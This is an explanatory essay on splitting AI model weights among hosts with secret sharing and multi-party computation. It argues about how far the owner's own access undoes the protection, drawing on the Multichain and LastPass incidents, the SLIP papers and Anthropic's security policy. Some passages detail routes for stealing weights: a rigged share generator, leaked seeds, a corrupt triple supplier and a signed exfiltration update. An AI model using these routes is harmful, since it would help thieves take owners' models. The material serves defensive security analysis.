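# The model owner as trusted dealer: who can see every share when AI model weights are split among hosts

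## How weights are split among hosts, and who does the splitting

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the much shorter program that uses them, can run the model. A large language model has billions of weights, and the developer that trained it (the owner) has to put them on machines that can answer users' requests. Another company often runs those machines and can normally read what they hold in memory. The owner therefore has to trust that company and its staff, and anyone who breaks into the machines could also read the weights.

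*STIP*, a paper by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues for a security symposium in February 2026, describes two models the team had adapted, one as a campus chatbot and the other as an assistant for a carmaker's vehicles. The team's own computers were enough to train the models but not to serve them to users over the long term, so the team turned to public clouds that it did not want to trust with the weights. To protect the weights, it scrambled their rows and columns in a secret order.

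Secret sharing is a different remedy with a stronger mathematical guarantee. A party called the dealer turns each weight into several numbers, called shares. Each share goes to a different host, a company whose machines hold the share and compute on it. Recovering the weight takes a minimum number of shares, called the threshold, and fewer shares than that reveal nothing about the weight.

With secret sharing, every weight goes into every share, so each host stores a full-length file of numbers that look random. This takes more storage than cutting the file of weights into pieces, since two hosts have to keep two full-length files. But if the file were cut into pieces, a host that received the first forty layers could read those layers.

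### One weight, two hosts

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so to split a weight of 0.75, the dealer first multiplies it by 16, which keeps four binary digits after the point, and gets 12. All further arithmetic is modulo 256, which means adding or subtracting 256 until the result is between 0 and 255.

The dealer draws a random number from the range, say 201, and gives it to the first host. The second host gets 12 − 201 = −189, which is 67 modulo 256. Adding the shares gives 201 + 67 = 268, which is 12 modulo 256, and dividing by 16 recovers the weight, 0.75. This is additive secret sharing with a threshold of two out of two.

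The second host cannot learn anything about the weight from its share, 67. If the encoded weight is 12, the other share is 201. If it is 13, the other share is 202, and if it is 200, the other share is 133. Each possible weight matches exactly one value of the other share, and the dealer drew that share with equal chances for all 256 values, so knowing 67 makes no weight more likely than any other. The first host learns nothing either, because its share, 201, was drawn independently of the weight. More computing power would not help either host. The dealer needs a fresh random number for each weight. If it used 201 twice, the second host could subtract one of its shares from the other and learn the difference between two weights.

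Real systems use larger numbers. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes software from Facebook AI Research for running neural networks on shares. By default, the software keeps 16 binary digits after the point and works modulo 2^64.

### Any two of three

With additive sharing, if one host goes offline, the remaining shares are useless. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a scheme in which any k of n shares recover the secret and any k − 1 reveal nothing. When k is 2, the shares are points on a straight line that encodes the secret. Any two shares determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

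The dealer makes the secret the height of the line at x = 0 and picks the slope at random. With the secret 12, the slope 5 and arithmetic modulo 31, the line is

f(x) = 12 + 5x (mod 31)

and the three hosts receive f(1) = 17, f(2) = 22 and f(3) = 27. The first two hosts together can step back along the line to x = 0, where the height is 2·17 − 22 = 12. The second and third get there as well, with 3·22 − 2·27 = 12.

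From its own share, the first host knows only that the line passes through 17 at x = 1. That fits a secret of 12 with slope 5, but also a secret of 20 with slope 28, since 20 + 28 = 48, which is 17 modulo 31. Each of the 31 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and all slopes were equally likely, so the host learns nothing about the secret. Shamir's general proof uses the same argument with a curve in place of the line. For a threshold of k, the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret.

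### Running the model without putting it back together

Shamir had cryptographic keys in mind. In his example, a company's executives carry cards with shares of the key that signs its cheques. A device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs, and destroys its copy of the key. If hosts served a model this way, some machine would hold the complete plaintext weights, in directly usable form, each time a user sent a query.

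Multi-party computation (MPC) removes the rebuilding step. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a method by which several parties, each with a private input, compute a joint result and learn nothing about one another's inputs beyond what the result reveals. The idea dates from the 1980s, and *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek) describes its growth from a theoretical curiosity into a tool for building real systems. When hosts run a model this way, the user splits the request into shares too. The hosts compute on shares throughout, and the user adds up the shares of the answer.

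The hosts can add two shared values without sending each other anything. Suppose they also hold shares of 0.5, which the dealer encoded as 8 and split into 100 and 164. The first host adds its two shares and gets 201 + 100 = 301, which is 45 modulo 256. The second gets 67 + 164 = 231. Adding these results gives 45 + 231 = 276, which is 20 modulo 256, and 20/16 is 1.25, the sum of 0.75 and 0.5.

Multiplication cannot work like that. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then the product xy contains the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and each of those needs a number from both hosts. The usual way round this is a Beaver triple: two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, all three already in shares, so that no host knows them. The hosts reveal to each other only the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b. These give nothing away, because a and b are random and unknown to both. Each host can then compute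 its share of

xy = c + εb + δa + εδ

With x = 12, y = 8, a = 5 and b = 3, the differences are 7 and 5, and the formula gives 15 + 21 + 25 + 35 = 96. The product has eight binary digits after the point instead of four, so it stands for 96/256 = 0.375, which is 0.75 × 0.5. The hosts scale it back to four digits before they continue.

A neural network consists mostly of sums of products, with other functions in between. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) lists how much communication each kind of step needs. Additions need none. Matrix multiplications take a fixed number of rounds but move a lot of data. Comparisons, which many networks use to set negative values to zero, take more rounds the longer the numbers are. The pattern is the same in *SecureRouter* (2026), where the user and the model's provider hold the two shares themselves. This communication makes the method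 slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per generated token (a word or part of a word) for the first test on a model with seven billion weights.

### The non-collusion assumption

The guarantee depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that fewer hosts than the threshold will pool their shares or be compromised by the same attacker. With the additive scheme, all hosts but one can collude without learning a weight. Knott and colleagues prove the matching result for their whole protocol, as long as the colluding parties follow the prescribed steps and only try to learn from what they see. In the two-of-three example, the guarantee fails once two hosts collude or are compromised by the same attacker.

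The arithmetic does not enforce the assumption that the hosts keep their shares separate. Two hosts that collude can recover the weights with one addition per weight, and so can an intruder who has an administrator's password at both companies. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on who the hosts are and what staff, software and suppliers they have in common.

Seo and colleagues tighten the assumption by having every organisation that contributes a model also run one of the computing parties. The other parties then cannot rebuild the model without the share its provider holds. I think this is the strongest version of the assumption, at least against outsiders, but it requires the owner to run its own machines in the computation, and an owner may have turned to hosts because it lacks them.

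An attacker might break into one host this year and another the next. Shamir pointed out that the shares can be changed without changing the secret. In the example, adding the line 9x to the old one keeps the height at x = 0 the same and turns the shares 17, 22 and 27 into 26, 9 and 23. An attacker who took 17 from the first host before the change and 9 from the second host after it would compute 2·17 − 9 = 25, which is not the secret. If the hosts delete their old shares, the assumption only has to hold between one change and the next. Whoever picks the line 9x does not have to know the secret.

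### What the dealer knows

To make the shares, however, the dealer must first have the secret value, 12. In the additive example it computed 12 − 201, and in Shamir's scheme it wrote down a line whose constant term was 12.

CrypTen does the additive step a little differently, with the same result. The parties first generate random numbers that add up to zero, such as 201 and 55 modulo 256. The party that has the value then adds it to its own number, 55 + 12 = 67, and discards the value. The other parties cannot check that it has discarded the value. The example code in Knott and colleagues' paper loads an ordinary trained image classifier whole and only then converts it into shares.

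The owner of a trained model is the natural dealer because it already has the weights. In the system of Seo and colleagues, each model's provider splits its own weights and sends out the shares. Cryptographers call this party a "trusted dealer", meaning that the scheme offers no protection against it, not that anyone has found it trustworthy. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a 2024 specification from CFRG, a research group on internet cryptography, describes key generation with a trusted dealer in an appendix.

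Some authors use "trusted dealer" for a different party. Jandali and colleagues mention one that supplies random numbers before the computation starts, and CrypTen relies on a third party of this kind for its Beaver triples. This supplier never receives the weights, but it could work them out if it also saw the hosts' messages, since it knows that a is 5 and would see the difference 7. Triples are only random numbers, though, and the parties can produce them jointly with some extra work, an option that Knott and colleagues planned to add. Below, "dealer" always means the party that splits the weights.

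The threshold does not limit a dealer that keeps the weights. Shamir noted that a company could give its president three shares in a scheme with a threshold of three, so that the president could sign alone. The dealer can also act alone, but it needs no shares to do so, so a list of who holds which share would not show its access.

Verifiable secret sharing protects against a dealer who hands out inconsistent shares, but it doesn't stop the dealer from seeing every share. Suppose the dealer gives the third host 28 instead of 27. The first and second hosts would still recover 12, but the second and third would get 10, and the first and third would get 27. The three shares no longer match a single secret, and no host can tell from its own share. In a common form of verifiable secret sharing, the dealer publishes a locked version, called a commitment, of each number that defines the line, here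 12 and 5. Every host can test its share against these commitments without learning the numbers, and the host with 28 would find that its share fails.

A dealer that hands out the shares 17, 22 and 27 passes every test and still knows the weight, 12. The tests show only that the shares are consistent with one another. They don't limit what the dealer remembers, copies or leaves on a disk, and they can't show that 12 was the right weight to share.

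Some secrets can be split without a dealer. In distributed key generation, several parties jointly create shares of a random number that none of them ever knows. This works for a cryptographic key because any random number will do, whereas a model weight has to be the particular number that training produced. Much of the disagreement about splitting models among hosts stems from this difference.

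On one view, splitting the weights among hosts doesn't protect them from someone who gets into the owner's systems. That person can take the plaintext weights there, or use the owner's authority over the hosts to collect the shares, however many hosts there are.

Others answer that the split was meant to protect against the hosts, and that it does so regardless of what the owner keeps, because a thief inside one hosting company still gets only random numbers.

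A third position is that engineers could remove the dealer by creating the weights as shares from the start, or restrict it so that no single person or system on the owner's side can split the weights alone.

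## The case that the owner's access undoes the split

Someone who wants to steal a split model can target the owner's systems instead of the hosts. Before the weights are split, they pass through a series of these systems, several of which handle the whole model. The systems that convert, split, encrypt and deliver the weights form the provisioning pipeline. If one person or one stolen password in the pipeline is enough to get the weights, a thief can ignore the hosts, however many there are.

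The argument depends on who has access to what, and it holds even if the mathematics is sound. The easiest way to see this is to follow one version of a model from training to the hosts.

### One model version on its way to the hosts

Suppose a model's owner wants to split it between host A and host B. The model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, so the file is 2 terabytes. Companies will organise the work differently, but most of the following steps have to happen somewhere.

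Training leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, in a large storage system. Researchers read it, and so do programs that test the model or prepare it for release. Each program logs in through a service account, an account for software. Anyone with permission to read the checkpoint can copy the whole model before it is split into shares, and so can anyone who steals a researcher's login or a service account's credential. The storage system's administrator may not have that permission at first but can usually grant it.

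The owner then has to convert the file, because training uses floating-point numbers and secret sharing requires integers. With CrypTen's default settings, the conversion program multiplies each weight by 2^16, rounds it and writes it as a 64-bit integer. At eight bytes per weight, this produces a second plaintext copy of 8 terabytes, perhaps in temporary storage with its own permissions. An engineer who can read that storage can copy the model, and so can one who can edit the conversion program, by adding a line that sends the output to a second address.

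The share generator fills the dealer's role. The weights, the random numbers and both shares pass through its memory, where its operator can copy them. The operator could also replace the random number generator with one whose output only the operator can predict. The shares would still look random to both hosts, and they would pass every consistency test because they do add up to the weights. Months later, the operator could recalculate host A's share and would need to obtain only host B's to reconstruct the weights.

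Next, the owner encrypts each share with a key meant for one host, so that nobody can read it in transit. Until then, both readable shares may be in the same storage area, where a single service account with read access can add them together to recover the weights.

Each host needs a key to decrypt its share. A key-management system stores the keys and releases them according to rules, for instance that only certain machines at host A may receive host A's key. An engineer who can change the rules can let one machine receive both hosts' keys. That machine also needs the encrypted shares, but owners tend to guard encrypted files less closely than keys, so an ordinary account may be enough to download them. The payments company Ripple documents a similar arrangement for shares of signing keys. Each node encrypts its share under its own key, and the installation tool puts that key in the secrets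 store of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. If one company kept every node's key in its cloud account, the account's administrator could get all of them, just as the engineer could get both hosts' keys.

The owner's staff can reach the shares on the hosts through the deployment system. This system sends each host's machines the program that computes on the share, and the machines accept it because it carries the owner's digital signature. An engineer with the signing key and the deployment credential could send both hosts a program that uploads their shares to an outside address. This would look to each host's staff like a routine update from their customer. A host could stop the upload by blocking outgoing connections, unless the owner is also allowed to change that setting.

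Each update sends a new model through all these steps again. It can also create a leak that no insider planned. Suppose a weight changes from 12 to 14, and the engineers save a transfer by leaving host A's share at 201 and sending a new share only to host B. Host B's share goes from 67 to 69, which reveals that the weight rose by 2. If every weight is updated this way, host B learns all the changes without any help from host A. If anyone can download the old version, host B can add the changes to it and get the whole new model.

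The owner also has to keep either both old shares or the plaintext needed to recreate them, in case the new version fails and has to be rolled back. Anyone using an account that can read these backups can take the model. The owner keeps additional plaintext copies for training and testing.

The identity system controls access to all of these systems by checking logins and determining what each account may do. Its root account can give itself the rights of the checkpoint administrator or the share generator's operator, so a thief who controls that account can steal the weights at whichever step is easiest.

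### Minimal qualified sets

A qualified set is a group of people, credentials or machines that together can recover the weights. It is minimal if it needs every one of its members. On paper, a two-of-two split has a single minimal qualified set, {host A, host B}. For the release described above, the list is longer:

- {host A, host B}
- {checkpoint administrator}
- {share-generator operator}
- {root account of the identity system}

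A thief needs only one of these sets. If the owner adds a third host and raises the threshold to three, the top line becomes {host A, host B, host C} and the rest of the list stays the same. The smallest set still has one member, as it did before the owner split the model. This is the main argument that the owner's access undoes the split.

The size of a set is a crude measure. One well-guarded root account may be harder to take over than two careless hosts, and the list doesn't include probabilities. The owner can still use the list to see where adding hosts can't help.

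The list of minimal sets of people who can recover the weights can also change without any change to the cryptography. Suppose one engineer can download the encrypted shares and another can change the rules for releasing keys. Neither can recover the weights alone, so the minimal set is {storage reader, key administrator}. If someone then gives the key administrator access to the storage, perhaps to fix an urgent fault, the set shrinks to {key administrator}. To keep the list accurate, the owner has to know every permission in the pipeline, including those that one account can grant to another.

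### A short seed in place of a long share

Other sets are easy to miss because they arise from two shortcuts in the protocol, not from anyone's job title. One is a well-known way to avoid sending host A its full share, which is 8 terabytes of random numbers. The dealer picks a random 32-byte string, called a seed, and sends only that. Host A feeds the seed into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short string into a long run of random-looking numbers and always produces the same run from the same string.

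Write G_i(s) for the i-th number that the generator produces from the seed s. For each weight w_i, the shares are

host A: G_i(s)

host B: w_i − G_i(s)

Anyone who has the seed and host B's file can run the generator, which is not secret, and add

(w_i − G_i(s)) + G_i(s) = w_i

for every i. The set {seed, host B} is therefore qualified. Host A had the seed from the start, but it may not be the only one. Copies could remain in the share generator's memory, in the message that delivered the seed, in a log file, or in the backup that the owner keeps for a rollback.

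The seed replaces host A's share but is far smaller, since even the original weights, at 2 terabytes, are more than 60 billion times its size. Copying host A's full 8-terabyte share would take about 18 hours at one gigabit per second, and a monitor that looks for unusually large transfers might catch it. The seed is 64 characters long when written in hexadecimal and fits in a chat message or a photograph of a screen. The thief still needs all 8 terabytes of host B's share. That is a serious obstacle for someone on the owner's side, but a much smaller one for an accomplice at host B, who can use the seed where the share is already stored.

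Adding hosts does not necessarily help. With three hosts, the owner can send seeds to two of them and a full-size file only to host C. If the owner stores both seeds in one place, anyone who can read them there needs only host C's file to reconstruct the weights.

Using a seed also weakens the split itself. Host B could learn nothing from a truly random share, however much computing power it had, but with a seed it could in principle try all 2^256 possibilities and keep the one that turns its share into plausible weights. No computer can do this, so the weakness is theoretical as long as the seed is really random. If an engineer derived the seed from a short password, host B could find it by guessing.

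### The supplier of random triples

The other shortcut is the outside supplier of the triples a, b and c = ab that the hosts use for multiplication. When the hosts multiply a weight x by a number y computed from the user's request, they reveal to each other the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b. Someone who has both the supplier's numbers and these differences can compute

x = a + ε and y = b + δ

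and so gets the weight and the user's data as well.

Real systems do this for a whole layer at a time. The weights form a matrix W, the supplier provides a random matrix A of the same size, and the hosts reveal E = W − A. Adding A to E gives W. If the model uses all its weights for every request, a supplier who sees the differences revealed during a single request can recover the entire model.

Both hosts see E, so {triple supplier, host A} and {triple supplier, host B} are qualified sets. If the owner splits the weights additively among ten hosts, a thief can recover them by compromising the supplier and any single host, rather than all ten hosts, because every host sees the revealed differences.

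A corrupt supplier can expose the weights without an accomplice. It can make a, b and c all zero, which is a valid triple because 0 × 0 = 0. It splits a into shares of 88 and 168, which add up to 256, or zero modulo 256. Neither host can tell from its own share that a is zero, and the triple passes a test of whether c equals ab. But for a weight of 12, the difference ε is 12 − 0 = 12, so the hosts reveal the weight to each other. They would notice only if they checked whether the differences still looked random.

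If the owner runs the supplier of the triples, the engineer in charge of it belongs to a qualified set, a group that can together reconstruct the weights, even without permission to read any checkpoint. The hosts can close this route by producing the triples jointly.

### Multichain, 2023

In one cryptocurrency case, a single account had access to every share, though the shares were of a signing key, not a model. Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains. Users deposited assets on one blockchain, and Multichain locked the assets and issued tokens of equal value on another. A network of MPC nodes controlled the deposits by signing transactions jointly, and no node could sign alone. LI.FI, a business partner, described the nodes in *Multichain* as belonging to various organisations, institutions and individuals. The Fantom Foundation, which runs a blockchain and later sued Multichain, contended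 that the user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", according to a Singapore judge's damages ruling in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Faizal, 2024).

Multichain's keys probably never had a dealer. CoinMarketCap, relaying Multichain's documentation, describes distributed key generation, in which each node independently produces part of the key. LI.FI instead describes a single key that Multichain divided among the nodes, which would require a dealer. The software fits the documentation better. Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain*, a security advisory, describes a joint ceremony in which every party generates and broadcasts its own values. Verichains also found a flaw that let one malicious party recover the key, and Multichain patched the flaw in December 2022.

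On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The team then learned that the node operators had lost access to the node servers. According to the team's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities*, all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. His family logged in on 4 June, using information on his home computer.

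Two large movements of money followed in July. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million, by Faizal's figure, to unknown addresses. DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* put the sum at $125 million. Zhaojun's sister reported finding a login from Kunming on the cloud platform, along with a series of transfers, but Multichain did not name a culprit in its statement. On 9 July the sister moved the remaining assets, worth $220 million according to The Block, to addresses she controlled. Multichain described this as an attempt to preserve them. Police detained her four days later. Blockworks' *Multichain* blamed her and Zhaojun for the 7 July transfers as well, a claim that Multichain's statement does not make.

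Nobody seems to have established who made those transfers. Faizal made no finding on the merits, since Multichain had not taken part in the case and most of the facts came from Fantom. In the summer of 2024, DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions the $125m Multichain hack was an inside* reported suspicions of an inside job and recalled an earlier theory that local police had extorted the company. Fantom's head told the outlet he was still unsure. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators, extending freeze on stolen* (2025) reports that the US Justice Department could not identify the hackers either, and that the department told the company that had frozen some of the stolen money it would lift its seizure warrant.

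The sister's transfer is the better evidence. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she was a node operator, yet she moved assets that were supposed to need the agreement of several nodes, presumably through the login that the family had found in June. Each minimal qualified set was meant to be a group of nodes large enough to sign, but in practice Zhaojun's cloud login alone was also one. The nodes had generated the key without a dealer, but this didn't prevent the problem because one cloud account controlled all the machines that held the shares. Proposals to protect model weights by removing the dealer face the same problem.

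It is also not unusual for one company to run all the nodes. DFNS, which provides wallets for digital assets, has its signers generate keys without a dealer and recommends requiring three of five signers to agree. In its default option, which it calls its most popular, DFNS runs all the signers and stores all the shares. Whether one person at DFNS could access three shares depends on the company's internal controls.

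The Multichain case differs from split model weights in several ways. Hosts A and B would be separate companies with separate cloud accounts, so the owner's chief executive could not simply log in to both. A thief on the owner's side would have to use the deployment system or take the weights before the split. Whoever controlled Multichain's nodes could also move the money by making them sign, without copying the key. Making the hosts compute produces only the model's answers, and a thief who wants the weights still has to move terabytes of data.

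Other differences make a model owner's position worse. Multichain's users could see on a public ledger that the money had gone, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The weights also begin as a complete file in the owner's storage, whereas Multichain's signing key began as separate shares.

### LastPass, 2022

The breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, is closer to the key-release and rollback steps. In *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, its chief executive, Toubba (2023), confirmed that an intruder targeted a senior DevOps engineer, one of the people who run the company's software systems, and reached its cloud backups. One database in the backups was encrypted with a key that LastPass stored elsewhere, but the intruder stole that key in the same attack.

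In an update quoted by Computer Weekly, LastPass said the intruder targeted this engineer, one of four with access to the decryption keys for the cloud storage, because the company's production data centres were strongly protected. If that is right, it matches what critics of splitting would predict for a model, that a thief will target the owner when the hosts are well protected.

People often tell the story as a breach through one engineer, but it took two employees. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reconstructed the sequence when it fined the company £1.2 million. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), a thief needed three things to read the main backup:

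- the storage key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form in a source code repository
- a decryption key to unlock the storage key
- an access key for the cloud account

LastPass lost the encrypted storage key first, when an intruder got into a software developer's laptop and copied part of the company's source code. The company did not replace that key because the decryption key was stored separately, in the password vaults of only four senior engineers.

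On 12 August 2022 an intruder broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a media program, and recorded the engineer's master password. The engineer's vault contained both of the missing items. LastPass replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution, but the intruder exported the vault's contents on 20 August. The ICO says more than one intruder may have been involved.

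On paper, the backup's qualified set was three separately stored secrets, but in practice the developer's laptop and any one of four engineers' vaults were enough. The senior engineers could probably read the source code repository, and if so, each of them alone was a qualified set.

The copying continued until 22 September. Amazon's cloud service raised an alarm about further activity on 15 October, but the LastPass security team did not hear of it until 2 November because of a mix-up over who was responsible. An owner that counts on noticing terabytes of weights as they leave is assuming that its own alarms would reach the right people sooner.

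The case has two weaknesses as evidence about split weights. First, LastPass had not divided the backup among independent companies, so the breach tested how well it protected its keys, not how well secret sharing works. Second, the passwords in customers' vaults stayed encrypted under master passwords that only the customers had, so LastPass could not lose the key to them, and the ICO found no sign that anyone had read them in unencrypted form. The owner of a trained model, by contrast, produced the weights itself and had them in plaintext before they were split.

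## The case that splitting still protects against the hosts

Supporters of splitting can accept the whole list of minimal qualified sets, including the three that need only one person or account on the owner's side. They argue that the owner already had the weights before the split, so it gains nothing by keeping them. But splitting stops people at any single host from reading the model, which anyone there with enough access could do before.

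### What the security definition promises

When an owner supplies the weights, MPC's security guarantee limits what the hosts can learn. MPC doesn't keep an input secret from the party that supplied it.

Cryptographers define what it means for a party to learn nothing extra by asking whether its view could be forged. The view consists of the party's own input, its random numbers and the messages it receives. A program called a simulator gets only what the party is entitled to know and has to produce a fake view. If nobody can tell the fake from the real one, the party has learned nothing extra, because it could have run the simulator itself.

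In the earlier example, the second host's share of the weight 12 was 67. This host is entitled to know nothing about the weight, so the simulator draws a random number from 0 to 255. The real share also takes each of these values with equal probability, so the simulated share is indistinguishable from it. For the owner, the simulator starts with 12, which is the owner's own input, and can easily produce 201 and 67 from it. The owner therefore passes the test even though it knows the weight and both shares.

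An employee who copies the checkpoint therefore breaks the owner's rules, and probably the law, but doesn't contradict any theorem about MPC, so the theft doesn't show that the mathematics has failed. The owner's model has still been stolen, and a company that advertises that "no single party can read the model" is claiming too much unless it explicitly excludes itself.

The hosts still learn how many layers the model has and how large each layer is, because they run the program. Someone at a host can also open an ordinary customer account and use the model's answers to train an imitation.

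### What each attacker gets

The table compares two arrangements. In the first, each host has the whole model in readable form. In the second, each of two hosts has one additive share, and both shares are needed to recover the weights.

| Attacker | Whole model at each host | One share at each of two hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator at one host | The weights | One share, which reveals nothing about the weights |
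| Intruder at one host | The weights | One share |
| Court order to one host | The weights | One share, unless the court can also compel the other host or the owner |
| Physical seizure of one host's machines | The weights | One share, but the service stops |
| Two hosts together | The weights, which each already has | The weights |
| Owner-side insider | The weights | The weights |

Splitting helps in the first four rows and makes no difference in the last two. How much it helps in those four depends on the choice of hosts. If both are in the same country, one court may be able to order both to hand over their shares.

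The table also applies only to hosts that look at the data they hold without interfering with the computation. The proof by Knott and colleagues covers parties that follow the prescribed steps, but an intruder who controls a host's machines can make them send false numbers. Some protocols detect this, but they add overhead.

An owner that gives three hosts a full copy each adds {host A}, {host B} and {host C} to the list of qualified sets. A two-of-three split adds only pairs of hosts. The owner's own entries stay on the list either way, but splitting can still take many people off it, since with full copies it includes anyone with sufficient access at any one of the three companies.

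### SLIP: a trusted machine and an untrusted one

Published schemes openly assume a trusted owner. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, developed mostly at Microsoft, for running a model partly on cheap, exposed machines such as customers' laptops. The paper assumes that the attacker has unlimited physical access to the exposed machine and full administrator rights on it. It treats the other machine, which might be the owner's server, as "a completely trusted entity".

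SLIP does not give the two machines equal, random-looking shares. The trusted machine keeps a small part of the model that matters a great deal, and the untrusted one gets the bulk of it in readable form. To find the important part, SLIP uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix of weights into a sum of simple matrices ordered by size. For a tiny layer, with a semicolon between rows, this could be

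(5, 3; 3, 5) = (4, 4; 4, 4) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

The trusted machine keeps the first matrix on the right-hand side and sends the second away. In practice, it must keep more than one component, because Refael and colleagues found that an attacker who lacks only the largest component can calculate it from a small number of queries.

Suppose the layer's input is (2, 1), for which the correct product is (13, 11). The machines compute it as follows:

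1. The trusted machine adds a random mask, say (7, 3), and sends (9, 4).
2. The untrusted machine multiplies this by its matrix and returns (5, −5).
3. The trusted machine subtracts the mask's contribution, (4, −4), which it calculated beforehand. This leaves (1, −1).
4. It adds the product from its own matrix, (12, 12), and gets (13, 11).

Without the mask, the untrusted machine would see each layer's input and output, and after enough queries it could solve for the missing weights. The real protocol works modulo a large prime, so the masked input is as random as a share.

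To calculate (4, −4), the trusted machine multiplied the mask by the untrusted machine's matrix. It therefore needs both parts, and Refael and colleagues acknowledge that it has to keep the original matrices of every layer it splits. Someone who breaks into the trusted machine gets those layers whole. The masks also limit how much work the trusted machine saves, because each query needs a new mask, and preparing it takes about as much multiplication as the machine later hands over.

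### What SLIP-SEC proves

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) supplies the formal proofs. Its definition of security requires a simulator only for the untrusted machine, because nothing is hidden from the trusted one. The simulator gets the user's input, the model's output and the untrusted machine's part of the weights, and must forge everything that machine sees during the computation. It succeeds by sending random vectors in place of the masked ones.

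A second protocol deals with an untrusted machine that returns wrong results. Before the computation, the trusted machine draws a secret random vector, say (2, 5), and multiplies it by the untrusted machine's matrix, which gives (−3, 3). When the answer (5, −5) arrives, it checks two short sums:

2·5 + 5·(−5) = −15

(−3)·9 + 3·4 = −15

They match, so it accepts. If the untrusted machine had returned (6, −5), the first sum would have been −13. A cheat who doesn't know the secret vector can only guess. With k such vectors, a prime p and L layers, the chance that a wrong result gets through is at most L/p^k. For 100 layers, one vector and a prime near 2^61, this bound is below one in 10^16.

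Both proofs assume that the split is "safe", meaning that the untrusted machine's part doesn't really help a thief who can already query the model. Most of the risk lies in this assumption, and the evidence for it is experimental. Refael and colleagues removed fewer than ten components from some types of layer in a single block of a language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 10 into the thousands. They then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training it further on a public dataset, but the model did not recover when they had offloaded between 92 and 97.5 per cent of it. This is encouraging, but they tested one kind of attack on one small model, and a thief who wanted a frontier model would have reason to spend far more on the repair.

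The 2024 protocol also seems to have a gap. It splits only the layers that matter most and leaves the others entirely to the untrusted machine. If a split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the untrusted machine computes that layer's input and later receives its output unmasked. It could then solve for the layer's weights, which the masks were meant to prevent, at least if the layer's nonlinear function can be inverted. Jain and colleagues avoid this by splitting every layer, but they work out their proof only for simple fully connected networks and say that it extends to other networks.

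Jain and colleagues leave side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use), weak random numbers and network attacks to whoever builds the system. Neither their method nor that of Refael and colleagues protects against a thief who copies the model's behaviour through queries. Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defence against this, only makeshift ones such as limiting the number of queries.

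### Are a host's employees insiders?

How much an owner should fear its hosts is a separate question, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued about in public. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version in force from May 2025, it promised strong protection of the weights against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams", under its ASL-3 standard. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights". The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026).

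Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He inferred from Claude's availability on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft that all three had the weights in their data centres. An executive at one of them could order a team to extract the weights, he wrote, and the team would have practically unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent, but the policy had made no exception for attackers who were unlikely to try.

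Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including clouds. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the complaint.

A second defender, whom Habryka calls Holden, is almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic. He also considered the scenario out of scope and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka answered that nobody outside Anthropic would read "insiders" to include another company's staff. He estimated that this reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

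Karnofsky then narrowed his position, writing that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and did not know why the policy referred to "systems" instead. He counted a host's employees as in scope if they could touch the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. Habryka doubted it. Their argument had largely shifted from wording to whether the hosts' controls would hold against the hosts' own management, which outsiders can't check.

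A split would make that question less important. Habryka started from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. If three providers each have the whole model, a thief can steal it from the least secure one. With a two-of-three split, the thief has to steal from two of them, and an executive who controls only one provider gets random numbers, however the policy classifies him. Splitting doesn't help if a host already saw the weights while the model was training on its machines.

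The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers guard against theft by individuals and "relatively small teams". An espionage team backed by an executive doesn't fit that description well. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, the policy recommends protection against well-resourced thieves too.

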